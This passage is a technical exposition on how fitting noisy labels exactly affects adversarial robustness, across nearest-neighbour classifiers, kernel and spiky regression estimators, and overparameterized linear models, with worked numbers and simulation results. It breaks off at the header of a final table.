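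The distances that Yang and colleagues measured support this. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between a test image and a training image with a different recorded label was 0.220, while the usual attack radius is 0.031. In MNIST, the smallest distance was 0.812 and the usual radius is 0.1. The recorded labels include the datasets' existing mistakes, so an attacker using these radii cannot move any test image onto a training image with a different label, whether that label is right or wrong. If existing wrong labels make networks vulnerable on these data, the errors must spread well beyond the mislabelled images. The section on neural networks discusses how networks spread them.

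The theorem can give a useful guarantee even in high dimension, because C need not contain all the inputs. Paleka and Sanyal give an example in which most inputs are spread across a unit cube but a minority lie in a small cube with sides of length r. A single ball covers the small cube in any number of dimensions. If 20% of inputs come from the small cube and the noise rate is 10%, about 1,500 examples guarantee an adversarial risk of at least 5% with 95% confidence. The theorem still gives no useful guarantee for the inputs spread across the unit cube.

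### A robust exact fit on a sphere

Paleka and Sanyal proved that, without further assumptions, the theorem cannot be strengthened to require fewer examples. They did so by constructing a classifier that fits noisy labels exactly and still resists attack.

The inputs are spread uniformly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions. The correct label is 1 where the first coordinate exceeds 1/2 and 0 elsewhere, and the attacker may move an input by a straight-line distance of less than 1/4. The classifier outputs the recorded label at each training point and the correct label everywhere else. The classifier's adversarial risk goes to zero as d grows, for a training set of 1.01^d examples and any noise rate below 100%.

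An attack on this classifier can succeed only if the input lies within r of a mislabelled training point or within r of the boundary between the classes. Both are extremely rare on a high-dimensional sphere, because almost all of its surface lies close to the equator, whichever point is chosen as the north pole. Nearly every point is therefore about a quarter-turn from a given training point, at a distance of about 1.41. The share of the surface within 1/4 of the training point shrinks exponentially with d, and the number of training points grows too slowly to compensate. In 1,000 dimensions, the training set has about 21,000 examples, and the proof gives an upper bound on the adversarial risk of less than four in a million.

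A first coordinate above 1/4 is very rare, so the boundary is just as hard to reach, and almost every input belongs to class 0. A boundary through the middle of the sphere would split the classes evenly, but then nearly every input would lie close to it, and an attacker could change even a perfectly correct classifier's answer.

The number of balls needed to cover the sphere grows exponentially with d, so the general theorem applies there only to exponentially large training sets. The construction shows that any theorem about all input distributions and all interpolating classifiers must have this requirement. However, the classifier in the proof has the correct labels built in. An ordinary learning algorithm has to infer them from the noisy examples, so the construction does not show that it would find such a robust fit.

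### Random flips and chosen flips

Uniform noise puts wrong labels in random places. A poisoner, someone who tampers with the training data, could put them where they expose the most inputs. On the unit interval, 100 evenly spaced wrong labels are enough to place every input within 0.005 of one. If the 100 wrong labels are placed at random, 63% of inputs are that close, so random noise already exposes most of the inputs that a poisoner could.

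Paleka and Sanyal compared the two in general. Their poisoner chooses the positions of k mislabelled examples in a training set of n, where k = qn. Suppose a share R of inputs lies within r of one of them. Uniform noise, also at rate q, then acts on a separate random training set of T examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, at least R/2 of inputs lie within 2r of a wrong label if

T ≥ (2k / (qR)) · (ln k + ln(1/δ))

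The proof reuses the step that discards sparse balls. We draw a ball of radius r around each of the poisoner's k points and discard those that hold less than R/(2k) of the inputs. The remaining balls together hold at least R/2. With enough random examples, a wrong label lands in each of them, because uniform noise places wrong labels in proportion to how common the inputs are. That label can fall anywhere in the ball, and two points in a ball of radius r can be 2r apart, so the radius doubles. The logarithm appears because many wrong labels land in balls that already have one before every ball has been hit, just as a collector of random cards buys many duplicates before completing a set.

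The guarantee is weaker than Paleka and Sanyal suggest when they conclude from this result that uniform noise is almost as harmful as poisoning. Suppose an attacker can expose half of all inputs by flipping 100 chosen labels among 10,000 examples. At the same 1% noise rate, the formula requires about 304,000 random examples, about 3,000 of them mislabeled, to expose a quarter of inputs at twice the radius with 95% confidence. Doubling the radius is also a much larger concession in high dimensions, because it multiplies the volume within the attacker's reach by 1,024 in ten dimensions, compared with two on a line.

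### Wrong labels on rare inputs

Some patterns of noise do far less damage than uniform noise at the same overall rate. Paleka and Sanyal show this with inputs that lie on a line in intervals of width 1/2, separated by gaps of the same width. Half the inputs fall in a small number A of common intervals, and the other half are spread over a much larger number B of rare ones. The correct label is 0 everywhere.

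Let A be 10 and B be 100,000, with 2,000 training examples and an attack radius of 0.1. Uniform noise at a rate of 5% produces about 100 wrong labels, of which about 50 fall in the ten common intervals. For every interpolating classifier, those 50 labels put about 83% of the common inputs, or 41% of all inputs, within reach of an attack.

Suppose instead that all the labels in the common intervals are correct and 10% of the labels in the rare intervals are wrong. There are still about 100 wrong labels, but they are scattered over 100,000 intervals. Each wrong label can expose at most 40% of one interval, and each interval holds only 0.0005% of all inputs. A classifier that is wrong only at the mislabelled points therefore has an adversarial risk of at most 0.02%, about 2,000 times lower than under uniform noise.

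When n is roughly proportional to A, every classifier that fits uniform label noise exactly has an adversarial risk above a fixed level. When the noise falls only on rare inputs, some exact fit has a risk on the order of A/B. This shows only that a low risk is possible, because another classifier could fit the same labels and also make errors in the common intervals. Even when the average risk is low, the few rare inputs next to a wrong label remain fully exposed. Paleka and Sanyal argue that people do make more mistakes on unusual examples, and the section on neural networks discusses their evidence from human labelling errors in CIFAR.

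### Finding a wrong point that exists

A misclassified point within the attacker's reach may still be hard to find. In d dimensions, if the misclassified region is a ball of radius s inside the attacker's ball of radius r, a random move lands in it with probability (s/r)^d. If the region is half as wide as the attacker's range, the chance is 50% in one dimension, about 0.1% in ten and about 10^−30 in a hundred. If the classifier is wrong only at isolated points, random search has no realistic chance of finding one in any dimension.

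An attacker who has the training set doesn't need to search for inputs the classifier gets wrong, because the set contains the mislabelled examples. The attacker can change an input into any mislabelled example that is close enough. Each pixel can take only a limited number of values, but a mislabelled photograph is already a valid image file, so the attacker can submit it exactly. An attacker who has to print the picture and hold it up to a camera can't be that precise, and needs the classifier to be wrong on nearby images too.

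*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) analyses attackers who lack the training set. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the learning algorithm, the correct classes and how the inputs are distributed. They can learn anything else only through queries, in which they submit an input and see the predicted class. The query complexity is the number of queries needed to reach half of the highest possible adversarial risk. If the learning algorithm involves no randomness, an attacker with the training set needs no queries, because they can rebuild the classifier themselves.

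Głuch and Urbanke proved that the number of queries needed to attack the 1-nearest-neighbour rule can grow at least in proportion to the number of training examples. In their task, the two classes lie on two parallel line segments, and the attacker wants to reach a certain fraction of the highest possible risk. All labels are correct, and the errors come from stretches where one segment happened to receive few examples. The proof relies on predictions in one place giving little information about predictions far away. Randomly placed wrong labels are just as unrelated to one another, so a similar result seems likely for them, although Głuch and Urbanke did not study noise. Their measure concerns attacks on a large share of all inputs. Attacking a single input can take far fewer queries, as on the line in the first section, where about a hundred random tries were usually enough.

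Most practical attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest, instead of searching at random. Whether this works depends on the shape of the estimate around a wrong label. Under the weighted neighbour rule with ten neighbours, the predicted probability rises well before the predicted class changes, so an attacker who can see the probability can tell which way to change the input. If the output is only ever 0 or 1, it is flat almost everywhere, and the attacker has no gradient to follow.

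A missing gradient makes one type of attack fail but leaves the misclassified points in place. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences meant to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on missing or misleading gradients, and the paper describes attacks that get around this protection. As *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) points out, a failed attack means only that no adversarial example has been found yet.

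Even when small changes to an input can fool a classifier, an attacker sometimes cannot feasibly compute them. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, started with a classifier that small changes can fool and attached to every input a short digital signature, a string that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce. The new classifier rejects any input whose signature does not match. Misclassified inputs with valid signatures still exist nearby, because replacing a short signature is a small change. Finding one means forging a signature. An attacker with unlimited time could do this by trying every possible string, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, no attacker with realistic computing power can.

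Garg and colleagues also constructed a task in which the classifier may not reject any input. Attackers with realistic computing power almost never succeed on this task, while attackers with unlimited computing power make the classifier wrong about half the time. Both constructions depend on specially designed inputs. Ordinary photographs carry no signatures, and Garg and colleagues left open whether a similar gap between realistic and unlimited attackers can protect image classifiers.

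Another response is to count an input as vulnerable only if the share of moves within r that lead to a wrong answer exceeds a chosen tolerance, rather than if any such move exists. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach. On the line with r = 0.001, a single wrong stretch fills 1% of the attacker's window, so the input counts as vulnerable with a tolerance of 0.5% but not with one of 5%. A classifier that is wrong only at isolated points counts as robust at any tolerance, because those points have no volume.

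This measure suits disturbances that nobody chooses, such as camera noise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *PRBench* that it is often more practical, because many applications only need to keep the risk below an acceptable level. They compared training methods across 229 models and found that training against deliberately chosen changes usually improved resistance to random ones too, while training against random changes lost some resistance to chosen ones.

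Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023) showed in *It begins with a boundary* that the original measure ignores a misclassified input if most of the points around it are classified correctly. It can therefore miss the errors of a classifier that fits noisy labels exactly, such as a mislabelled training input at the tip of a narrow spike. Their corrected version adds the standard risk, so an input counts if it is misclassified or if too many of the points around it are. The corrected version still treats a correctly classified input next to the spike as safe, although an attacker who knows where the spike is can move the input onto it.

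## Smooth regression estimators forced through noisy data

The bounds in the last section apply to any classifier that fits noisy labels, whatever its shape. More precise results exist for regression, where labels are real numbers and the estimate is a curve or surface. A label is then

Y = g(X) + ξ

where g(x) is the true mean label at x and ξ is the label error, which averages zero. If labels are 0 or 1, g(x) is the true probability p(x), so results about regression also bear on probability estimates. The usual measure of an estimate ĝ is its squared risk, the average of (ĝ(X) − g(X))² over fresh inputs.

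### Why an accurate exact fit is rugged

An exact fit is off by ξ at every training input, and its steepness determines how far each error spreads. Suppose 1,000 training inputs are evenly spaced on the unit interval, the true mean is 0 everywhere, and every label is off by 1, up or down. A curve with slopes of at most 10,000 needs a distance of at least 0.0001 to return from an error of 1 to 0. Each training input therefore creates a peak or dip at least 0.0002 wide at its base, and the squared risk is at least 0.067. With slopes of up to 100,000, the risk can be as low as 0.0067. Ten times as many examples would need slopes ten times as steep for the same risk, so the risk can approach zero only if slopes grow faster than n. In d dimensions, neighbouring inputs are about n^(−1/d) apart, so slopes have to grow faster than n^(1/d).

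The maximum slope is a poor measure of smoothness when inputs are random. The closest two of 1,000 random points on the unit interval are typically about a millionth apart, so if their labels differ by 1, every exact fit has a slope of around a million somewhere. Theorists often use a Sobolev norm instead, which adds up the size of a function and its derivatives, up to a chosen order, over the whole space. Kernel interpolation picks the exact fit with the smallest norm defined by the kernel, and for common kernels such as the Laplace kernel, that norm is equivalent to a Sobolev norm.

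Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Mind the spikes* that fitting noisy labels exactly with the smallest-norm function fails in any fixed number of dimensions d. With Gaussian label errors, the squared risk stays above a fixed fraction of the noise variance, however many examples there are. The same happens without an exact fit if the mean squared training error is a fixed fraction below the noise variance and the norm is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. Gradient descent from a zero start always meets the norm condition, so it also fails once it has fitted that much of the noise. The theorem covers Sobolev norms of order between d/2 and 3d/4. For inputs on a sphere, a separate theorem covers every order above d/2, but only for the risk averaged over training sets. Both results extend to neural tangent kernels, which describe how extremely wide networks train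 when their weights barely move.

The proof in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* explains why a small norm implies broad peaks. It places a bump at each training input, as high as the label and narrow enough not to overlap with its neighbours. The sum of these bumps fits the data exactly, so the smallest norm among exact fits is no larger than the norm of this sum. An exact fit with nearly the smallest norm cannot have peaks much narrower than the bumps at most of the inputs, because such peaks would make its norm too large.

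In three dimensions, with a norm built from squared derivatives up to the second, a peak of height 1 and radius w has second derivatives of about 1/w² over a volume of about w³, so it contributes about w³/w⁴ = 1/w to the squared norm. Making all the peaks four times narrower doubles the norm and shrinks the badly fitted volume by a factor of 64. The theorem's lower bound on the risk falls by the same factor when the allowed norm doubles. Accuracy therefore requires a norm that grows without limit relative to the smallest norm that fits the data. The theorem also covers norms built from powers other than squares, which earlier work on kernels did not.

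Interpolation estimates derivatives even less accurately than values. *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation* (Yang, 2025) measures the error of kernel interpolation in norms between plain squared error and the kernel's own norm. For Sobolev kernels, the error does not shrink as the sample grows if the norm gives derivatives even slight weight. If the kernel's norm includes derivatives beyond the first, the paper's bound implies that the squared error in the first derivative grows almost as fast as n^(2/d). In one dimension, this is nearly n², consistent with the slopes of order n in the example above.

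### A smooth curve with a peak at every label

Haas and colleagues obtained an accurate exact fit by changing the kernel. They added a low, narrow peak to a smooth kernel:

k(x, x′) = k_smooth(x, x′) + ρ · k_peak(x, x′)

The function k_peak equals 1 at zero distance and is practically zero at the distance between any two training inputs. The estimate at x is the weighted sum Σ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ). To fit the label yⱼ exactly, the weights must satisfy

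Σᵢ aᵢ k_smooth(xⱼ, xᵢ) + ρ aⱼ = yⱼ

These are also the equations for ridge regression with the smooth kernel, a standard method in which the penalty ρ keeps the curve from following the noise. Away from the training inputs, the peaks vanish, leaving only the ridge curve. At training input j, the peak adds ρaⱼ, exactly the gap between the ridge curve and the label.

The squared risk approaches zero as n grows if ρ falls slowly enough and the peaks are narrow enough to fit between even the closest training inputs, which are about n^(−2/d) apart. For 1,000 examples and a Laplace peak, the required width is below 0.0000001 in one dimension, about 0.00006 in two and about 0.02 in ten. With suitable settings, the risk falls at the best possible rate, up to a logarithmic factor. Chhor, Sigalla and Tsybakov (2022), in *Benign overfitting and adaptive nonparametric regression*, instead reached the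 best rate by fitting a polynomial to the examples around x, using weights that become infinite at zero distance, and taking the polynomial's value at x. Their method works for true functions of any smoothness, even if it is unknown, whereas earlier results for such weights covered only limited smoothness.

The same idea works in a neural network. Most networks pass each neuron's input through the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Haas and colleagues added a small, fast wave to it:

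ReLU(x) + 0.014 · sin(100x + π/4)

Haas and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 20,000 hidden neurons on 15 noisy points from a circle. With a plain ReLU activation function, the test error rose as the network fitted the noise. With a wave added to the ReLU, the network soon fitted every label and its test error stayed close to the best achievable. The waves from thousands of neurons add up to peaks at the training inputs and cancel out in between. Removing the wave from the trained network left a smooth function close to the true one, so in this design the peaks can be discarded after training. Haas and colleagues leave open how to design such an activation function for more complex networks and datasets.

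They measured errors only at random inputs, not at inputs that an attacker has moved onto a peak.

### The largest label error within reach

Peng and Yang calculated how much such an attacker can gain. They define the adversarial squared risk as

R_r(ĝ) = E[ max over ‖x′ − X‖ ≤ r of (ĝ(x′) − g(X))² ]

This measure compares the estimate at the moved input with the true mean at the original one. It leaves out the noise in the fresh label, which is appropriate when the attacker cannot know that label in advance. Peng and Yang (2025) point out in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* that, for absolute errors, using the noisy label instead would add at most the average size of the noise.

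That earlier paper gives the minimax rate, which is the lowest risk that any method can guarantee for every true function in a class. The class consists of functions with smoothness β. If β is 1, the slope is bounded, and a larger β means that higher derivatives are bounded too. Up to constants, the minimax rate is

r^(2 min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β + d))

The n term is the usual rate for unaltered inputs. The r term appears because g can change over a distance r, so this error would remain even if g were known exactly. A local polynomial estimator that does not fit the labels exactly achieves the overall rate if it averages over wider neighbourhoods when attacks are stronger.

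The 2026 paper adds the requirement that the estimate come within a tolerance δ of every training label:

|ĝ(xᵢ) − yᵢ| ≤ δ for all i

(In the last section, δ stood for a failure probability.) An exact fit has δ = 0, and a small positive δ describes near-interpolation. The best guaranteed risk is then of the same order as the two terms above plus a third one, the average over x of

E[ max over training inputs xᵢ within r of x of (|ξᵢ| − δ)₊² ]

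The plus sign means that negative values count as zero, and the maximum is zero if no training input is within reach.

To prove the lower bound, let g be 0 everywhere, so that each label yᵢ equals its error ξᵢ. An estimate within δ of yᵢ is at least |ξᵢ| − δ from the true value of 0. An attacker who starts at x can move to any training input within r, and gains most by choosing the one with the largest label error. The squared error there is at least the maximum in the formula. Averaging over x gives the third term, up to a constant that allows for uneven density. The worst case over all g is at least as bad as g = 0. The other two terms still apply because requiring a close fit cannot improve on the best unrestricted method.

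To show that this risk is achievable, Peng and Yang started with a robust estimator and changed its values only at the training inputs. A continuous or smooth version with extremely narrow peaks does equally well. The third term is therefore the risk added by the best possible exact fit, and other exact fits may add more.

The table gives the third term for exact fits on the unit interval, assuming Gaussian label errors with variance 1 and ignoring the ends of the interval.

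| Training examples n | Radius r | Expected labels within reach | Extra squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 20 | 4.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 200 | 8.9 |

When few labels are within reach of the input change, the extra error is roughly their expected number times the noise variance. When many are within reach, the extra error grows only logarithmically with their number, because the largest of a set of Gaussian errors increases slowly with the size of the set.

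### How closely the estimate follows the labels

The extra term becomes negligible if the tolerance δ is at least a certain multiple of √(log n). However, an accurate estimator would stay within such a tolerance of every label even if it ignored the noise. The largest of 1,000 Gaussian label errors, for example, is usually between three and four standard deviations.

If δ grows more slowly than √(log n), some label errors exceed it by enough to matter. In that case, once r reaches about n^(−1/d), the guaranteed risk falls more slowly than any power of n. More data may still help, but far less than it does for an estimator that doesn't have to fit the noisy labels.

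The damage is greatest when δ stays below a fixed fraction of the noise's standard deviation (about 0.67 in the proof), which includes exact fits. As long as r is much smaller than n^(−1/d), the extra term is of order nr^d. When r is of order n^(−1/d), the risk stops shrinking. Once nr^d exceeds a multiple of log n, the risk grows without limit, in proportion to log(nr^d). Because the true function is bounded, predicting 0 everywhere is eventually better than any such fit.

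The threshold n^(−1/d) is roughly the distance between neighbouring training inputs, so an attacker who can move an input that far can expect to reach one of them. Much smaller attacks already worsen the convergence rate of an exact fit. For example, with 1,000 examples on a line and a true function with bounded slope, ignoring constants, an unrestricted estimator keeps its usual rate for attacks of up to n^(−1/3), or 0.1, while an exact fit keeps it only up to n^(−5/3), or 0.00001. At the threshold, which is 0.001 here, the exact fit's risk no longer falls as data accumulates.

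### More examples and more dimensions

For a fixed r, ten times as many examples put ten times as many labels within reach. In the last two rows of the table, this raises the extra error from 4.9 to 8.9. Peng and Yang call this the "curse of sample size". The first section described a similar effect for a classifier, where more wrong labels exposed more inputs. In regression with Gaussian noise, the largest error within reach also grows, so the extra error keeps growing even after every input is exposed. If a method does not have to fit the labels exactly, more data cannot worsen the best guaranteed risk.

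The threshold rises with the dimension d. With n = 1,000 examples, n^(−1/d) is 0.001 in one dimension, 0.03 in two, 0.25 in five and 0.5 in ten. Peng and Yang call this a "blessing of dimensionality", because widely spaced inputs are harder for an attacker to reach. This benefit applies only to the extra error from interpolation. The usual convergence rate, n^(−2β/(2β + d)), slows as d increases, so a high-dimensional estimate may be inaccurate even without an attack.

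### Simulated curves and fuel consumption

Peng and Yang tested the theory on three curves between −2 and 2, with Gaussian noise of variance 0.5. They repeated each simulation 100 times and reported the median loss at 100 test inputs. The table shows their Case 1, which uses the true curve x³ − x and 80 training examples.

| Method | Loss without attack | Loss at r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial, not fitted exactly | 0.072 | 0.158 |
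| Same curve, moved to within 0.91 of each label | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Same curve, moved to within 0.3 of each label | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Singular-kernel polynomial, exact fit | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour, exact fit | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Two-layer ReLU network, exact fit | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The top three methods have the same loss without an attack because they differ only at the training inputs, where no test input falls. Chhor and colleagues proved that the singular-kernel method is optimal for unaltered inputs. At r = 0, its loss is only slightly higher than the local polynomial's, but at r = 0.05 it is more than five times as high.

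This gap is close to what the formula predicts. With 80 inputs spread over a length of 4, an attacker with r = 0.05 can reach two of them on average. The extra error is then 1.5 times the noise variance, or about 0.73, and the measured gap between the two methods is 0.67. In Case 2, where the curve is x + cos(3x) and r is 0.1, increasing the training set from 80 to 300 examples lowered the local polynomial's loss from 0.191 to 0.121, while the singular-kernel method's loss rose from 1.233 to 2.246. The formula gives an extra error of about 1.2 with 80 examples and 2.2 with 300, and the measured gaps are 1.0 and 2.1. The singular-kernel method's extra error is therefore about the lowest that any interpolator could achieve.

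The ReLU network, which has the smallest weights of any that fit the labels exactly, does far worse than this minimum. It is also inaccurate without an attack, and its losses vary greatly between repetitions.

Peng and Yang also trained a network to predict the fuel consumption of 392 cars, using 100 random splits of 300 cars for training and 92 for testing. The network had three hidden layers and trained for up to 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. With only weight and horsepower as inputs, the median standard risk rose 14%, from 0.595 at epoch 30 to 0.681 at epoch 1,000. The adversarial risk at r = 0.1 rose 132%, from 1.313 to 3.042. The adversarial risk was lowest at epoch 20, ten epochs before the standard risk reached its minimum.

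With all the predictors included, both risks were lower and the adversarial risk rose less relative to the standard one, possibly because fewer training cars were within the attacker's reach. Each input runs from 0 to 1, and the attacker can change each by 0.1. If the cars were evenly spread, an average of about 12 would be within reach with two inputs, but only 0.004 with seven. The experiment does not isolate the effect of label noise, because longer training can make a network steeper in other ways and there was no comparison with clean labels, which do not exist for these data. The risks were also calculated from recorded fuel consumption, because the true mean is unknown.

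### From real-valued labels to 0 and 1

The proof with g = 0 doesn't work for 0/1 labels, because no label would ever be 1, but a constant p(x) of 0.1 can be used instead. About one label in ten is then 1, and an estimator that fits the labels exactly must predict 1 at those points, an error of 0.9. If a patient's record can be altered slightly to match one of those training examples, the predicted risk becomes 100% instead of 10%.

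An error in a probability cannot exceed 1, so the error cannot grow without limit as it does with Gaussian noise. For the four rows of the earlier table, the extra squared error with p(x) = 0.1 is about 0.02, 0.15, 0.70 and 0.81, and it cannot exceed 0.81, the square of 0.9. An extra error of 0.70 is still much worse than the 0.16 from predicting 1/2 everywhere. More data still increases the error, but only until nearly every input has a training point labeled 1 within reach.

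The threshold for r now depends on the number of wrong labels, nq, and is of order (nq)^(−1/d). Dividing the number of wrong labels by ten therefore raises the threshold tenfold in one dimension, as in the first section, but by only 26% in ten dimensions.

Gaussian errors have no upper limit, so the harmless tolerance has to grow with n, but a fixed tolerance can be enough for 0/1 labels. When p(x) is 0.1, for example, the true probability is within 0.9 of every label, so a tolerance of 0.9 is enough for any n. If the tolerance is below 1/2, the estimate must be on the wrong side of 1/2 at each wrong label, so it predicts the wrong class there.

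The failure of smooth kernels on unaltered inputs carries over less directly to classification. If an estimate settles at 0.3 where p(x) is 0.1, its squared error never vanishes, but the predicted class is still right. Haas and colleagues note that benign overfitting is more common in classification than in regression. For the distance-weighted rules of Barzilai and colleagues, an exponent of 2d keeps the classification error above zero, but the guaranteed minimum is only a constant times the fourth power of the noise rate.

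### Whether the result covers deep networks

Peng and Yang conclude that networks with more weights than they need, trained to fit the data, are "fundamentally incapable of achieving robustness" against such attacks. Their proof applies to any architecture. The wave that Haas and colleagues added restores accuracy on random inputs, but the fitted network still passes through the noisy labels, so an attacker who can reach them gains at least as much as before. The conclusion depends on several conditions, though, some easier to meet than others.

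The bound concerns the worst true function in a class, which might seem to leave room for networks to be robust on ordinary ones. For the extra term, this matters little. For any g, the estimate at a training input xᵢ differs from g(x) by at least

|ξᵢ| − δ − |g(xᵢ) − g(x)|

If g has bounded slope, the last part is at most proportional to r. When r is small enough that g changes by much less than the noise over that distance, the attacker gains nearly as much as if g were 0.

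The condition on training error is much stricter. The squared training errors must add up to less than a fixed multiple of the noise variance, however large the training set. With 50,000 examples and the constant from the proof, the mean squared training error must be below about 0.000009 times the noise variance. To show that gradient descent can reach this error, Peng and Yang cite a theorem from Kohler and Krzyżak's *Over-parametrized deep neural networks do not generalize well* (2019). In its simplest case, with a single input variable, the theorem requires n^37 small networks side by side and 2n^97 training steps. Even ten examples would require 10^37 small networks, which is far too many to build, so the theorem gives no evidence about practical networks. Real networks often fit their labels closely, but perfect training accuracy only requires the predicted class to match the label,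 not a squared error near zero. The condition is also stricter than necessary for the argument. An attacker needs only one closely fitted noisy label within reach, so a network that fits a fixed share of the labels that closely would be vulnerable in much the same way.

Kohler and Krzyżak also describe data on which near-exact fits fail without any attack. Each label is −1 or 1 with equal probability, so the true mean is 0, and the inputs take only a limited number of values. Fresh inputs therefore often coincide with training inputs, where a fit to a single label misses the true mean by 1. For large n, the worst-case squared risk of their network is at least 1/6. The accurate exact fits described earlier avoid this because the inputs there are assumed to have a continuous density, so they almost never repeat.

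The condition on dimension is the hardest for images to meet. The theory keeps the dimension d fixed while the number of examples n grows, and serious damage starts at input changes of around n^(−1/d). *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimates that ImageNet pictures, which consist of 150,528 numbers each, vary in only 26 to 43 dimensions. Even so, for a million examples n^(−1/d) is between 0.59 and 0.73, on a scale where the data fill a cube with sides of length 1. The usual attack radius is about 0.03 in pixel values, roughly twenty times smaller, though the two scales are not strictly comparable. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that images with different labels were more than two attack radii apart in all four of their collections, except for a handful of very noisy examples.

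At these radii, the extra term is practically zero for image classifiers, so the theorem does not rule out a robust exact fit. The theorem does imply vulnerability for data with few dimensions and noisy labels, such as the data on the cars' weight and horsepower.

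## Linear models with more weights than examples

Each attack described so far relies on a badly labelled training input close to the one under attack, and in high dimensions there may be none within reach. A linear model can be vulnerable even then. It predicts a weighted sum of an input's d coordinates, or features:

f(x) = ŵ · x = ŵ₁x₁ + … + ŵ_d x_d

Each feature has one weight, so M = d. Adding δ to the input changes the output by ŵ · δ, wherever the input lies. Among all changes of length r, one along ŵ has the largest effect, r‖ŵ‖, so the length of the weight vector, ‖ŵ‖, is the model's Lipschitz constant. Unlike the neighbour rules, a linear function cannot jump near a wrong label and stay flat elsewhere, so if fitting noise makes the weights large, every input becomes easier to attack.

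### The smallest weights that fit

Let the labels be Y = w · X + ξ, where w holds the true weights and the label error ξ has mean zero and variance σ². With more weights than examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit all the labels exactly. The minimum-norm interpolator is the shortest of them:

ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

The rows of the matrix X are the n training inputs, and y lists their labels. Gradient descent reaches the same solution if all the weights start at zero, as *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) notes. Each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, and only one such combination fits every label.

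Peng and Yang note that earlier results on interpolation and robustness concern particular estimators, so a different interpolator might be more robust. Among linear functions that fit the data exactly, the minimum-norm one is the least steep, because a linear function's slope is the norm of its weights. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) proves that adversarial training also leads to this solution if the attack radius used in training is below a certain threshold.

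Bartlett and colleagues worked out when the minimum-norm interpolator predicts well despite the noise. Suppose the features are uncorrelated, and divide them into k strong ones with high variance and many weak ones with low variance. Up to a constant factor, the label noise then adds

σ² (k/n + n/R)

to the squared risk. R is the effective number of weak features, which equals their actual number if they all have the same variance. The overfitting is benign if n is much larger than k but much smaller than R, and if the total variance of the weak features, T, is also much smaller than n. Otherwise the weak features would absorb the signal as well as the noise. With a fixed, infinite list of features, Bartlett and colleagues found that only a narrow range of variances meets these requirements. They are much easier to meet if the number of features is finite but grows faster than n.

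### A million weak features

Suppose the inputs have one strong feature with variance 1 and a million weak ones with variance 0.00001 each, so that T = 10. The true output is the strong feature alone. There are 1,000 training examples, and the label errors have variance 1. The formula gives a standard risk of about 1/1,000 + 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.002. Predicting 0 everywhere would give a risk of 1, so the exact fit is very accurate.

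It achieves this because the weak features of different inputs are almost perpendicular. For each input, they form a vector with a squared length of about 10, but the dot product of two such vectors is typically only about 0.01. The fitted weights on the weak features are close to

(1/10) · Σ ξᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ stands for the weak features of training input i. At training input j, the term with i = j contributes ξⱼ · 10/10, which is exactly the label error. The other 999 terms add up to about 0.03, and small adjustments to the coefficients cancel this remainder. At a fresh input all 1,000 terms are tiny, and they too add up to about 0.03. The square of that, 0.001, is half of the standard risk, and the other half comes from estimating the strong weight. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, describe benign overfitting in these terms, as a simple component that predicts plus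 a spiky one that fits the noise.

The spiky component barely affects the output at a random input, but its weight vector is long. Its 1,000 terms are nearly perpendicular, so ‖ŵ‖² is about the sum of their squared lengths, 1,000 · 10/100 = 100, and ‖ŵ‖ is about 10. A change of length 0.1 along ŵ therefore moves the output by about 1. A random change of the same length moves it by about 0.001, because hardly any of it points along ŵ. The change along ŵ is small compared with a typical input, which has length 3.3, and it shifts each weak feature by about 0.0001, or 3% of its standard deviation. It changes the true output by at most 0.1.

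If the sign of the output determines the class, the fitted model misclassifies about 1% of unaltered inputs. An attacker who can change each input by 0.1 can make it misclassify about 68%. Even a model with the true weights would misclassify about 8% under the same attack, because those inputs lie within 0.1 of the boundary.

The attack direction is mostly the sum of the training inputs' weak features, weighted by their label errors. The nearest training input is about 4.5 away, which is 45 times the 0.1 an attacker can move. Moving 0.1 towards a training input whose label is off by 1 would change the output by only about 0.02. The attacker can change the output fifty times as much by adding a little of every training input at once, so that 1,000 label errors all push it the same way. An input is therefore vulnerable even if it is far from the noisy labels. The same direction works on every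 input, so an attacker has to find it only once.

If the attacker is instead limited in how much they can change each feature, the largest possible change in the output is that limit times the sum of the absolute weights. In the example this sum is about 8,000, so changing every feature by 0.0001 can move the output by about 0.8. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, showed that the two kinds of limit can lead to very different behaviour as features are added. They also found conditions under which the adversarial error grows to infinity while the ordinary test error goes to zero.

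### Why benign overfitting makes the weights large

Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, proved that the example is typical. They used the adversarial squared risk from the last section. If the prediction is off by e before the attack, the attacker can raise the error to |e| + r‖ŵ‖ by moving along ŵ or directly against it. Squaring this and dropping the middle term gives

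adversarial risk ≥ standard risk + r² · (average of ‖ŵ‖²)

The adversarial risk is also at most twice the right-hand side, so the weight norm largely determines it.

When overfitting is benign, the average squared norm is at least a constant times nσ²/T, which is 100 in the example. Benign overfitting requires T to be much smaller than n, so nσ²/T must be much larger than σ². The weights on the weak features must be large to reproduce the label errors because those features have so little variance. The table extends the example to larger training sets, with T fixed at 10.

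| Training examples | Weak features | Standard risk | Weight norm | Output change at r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
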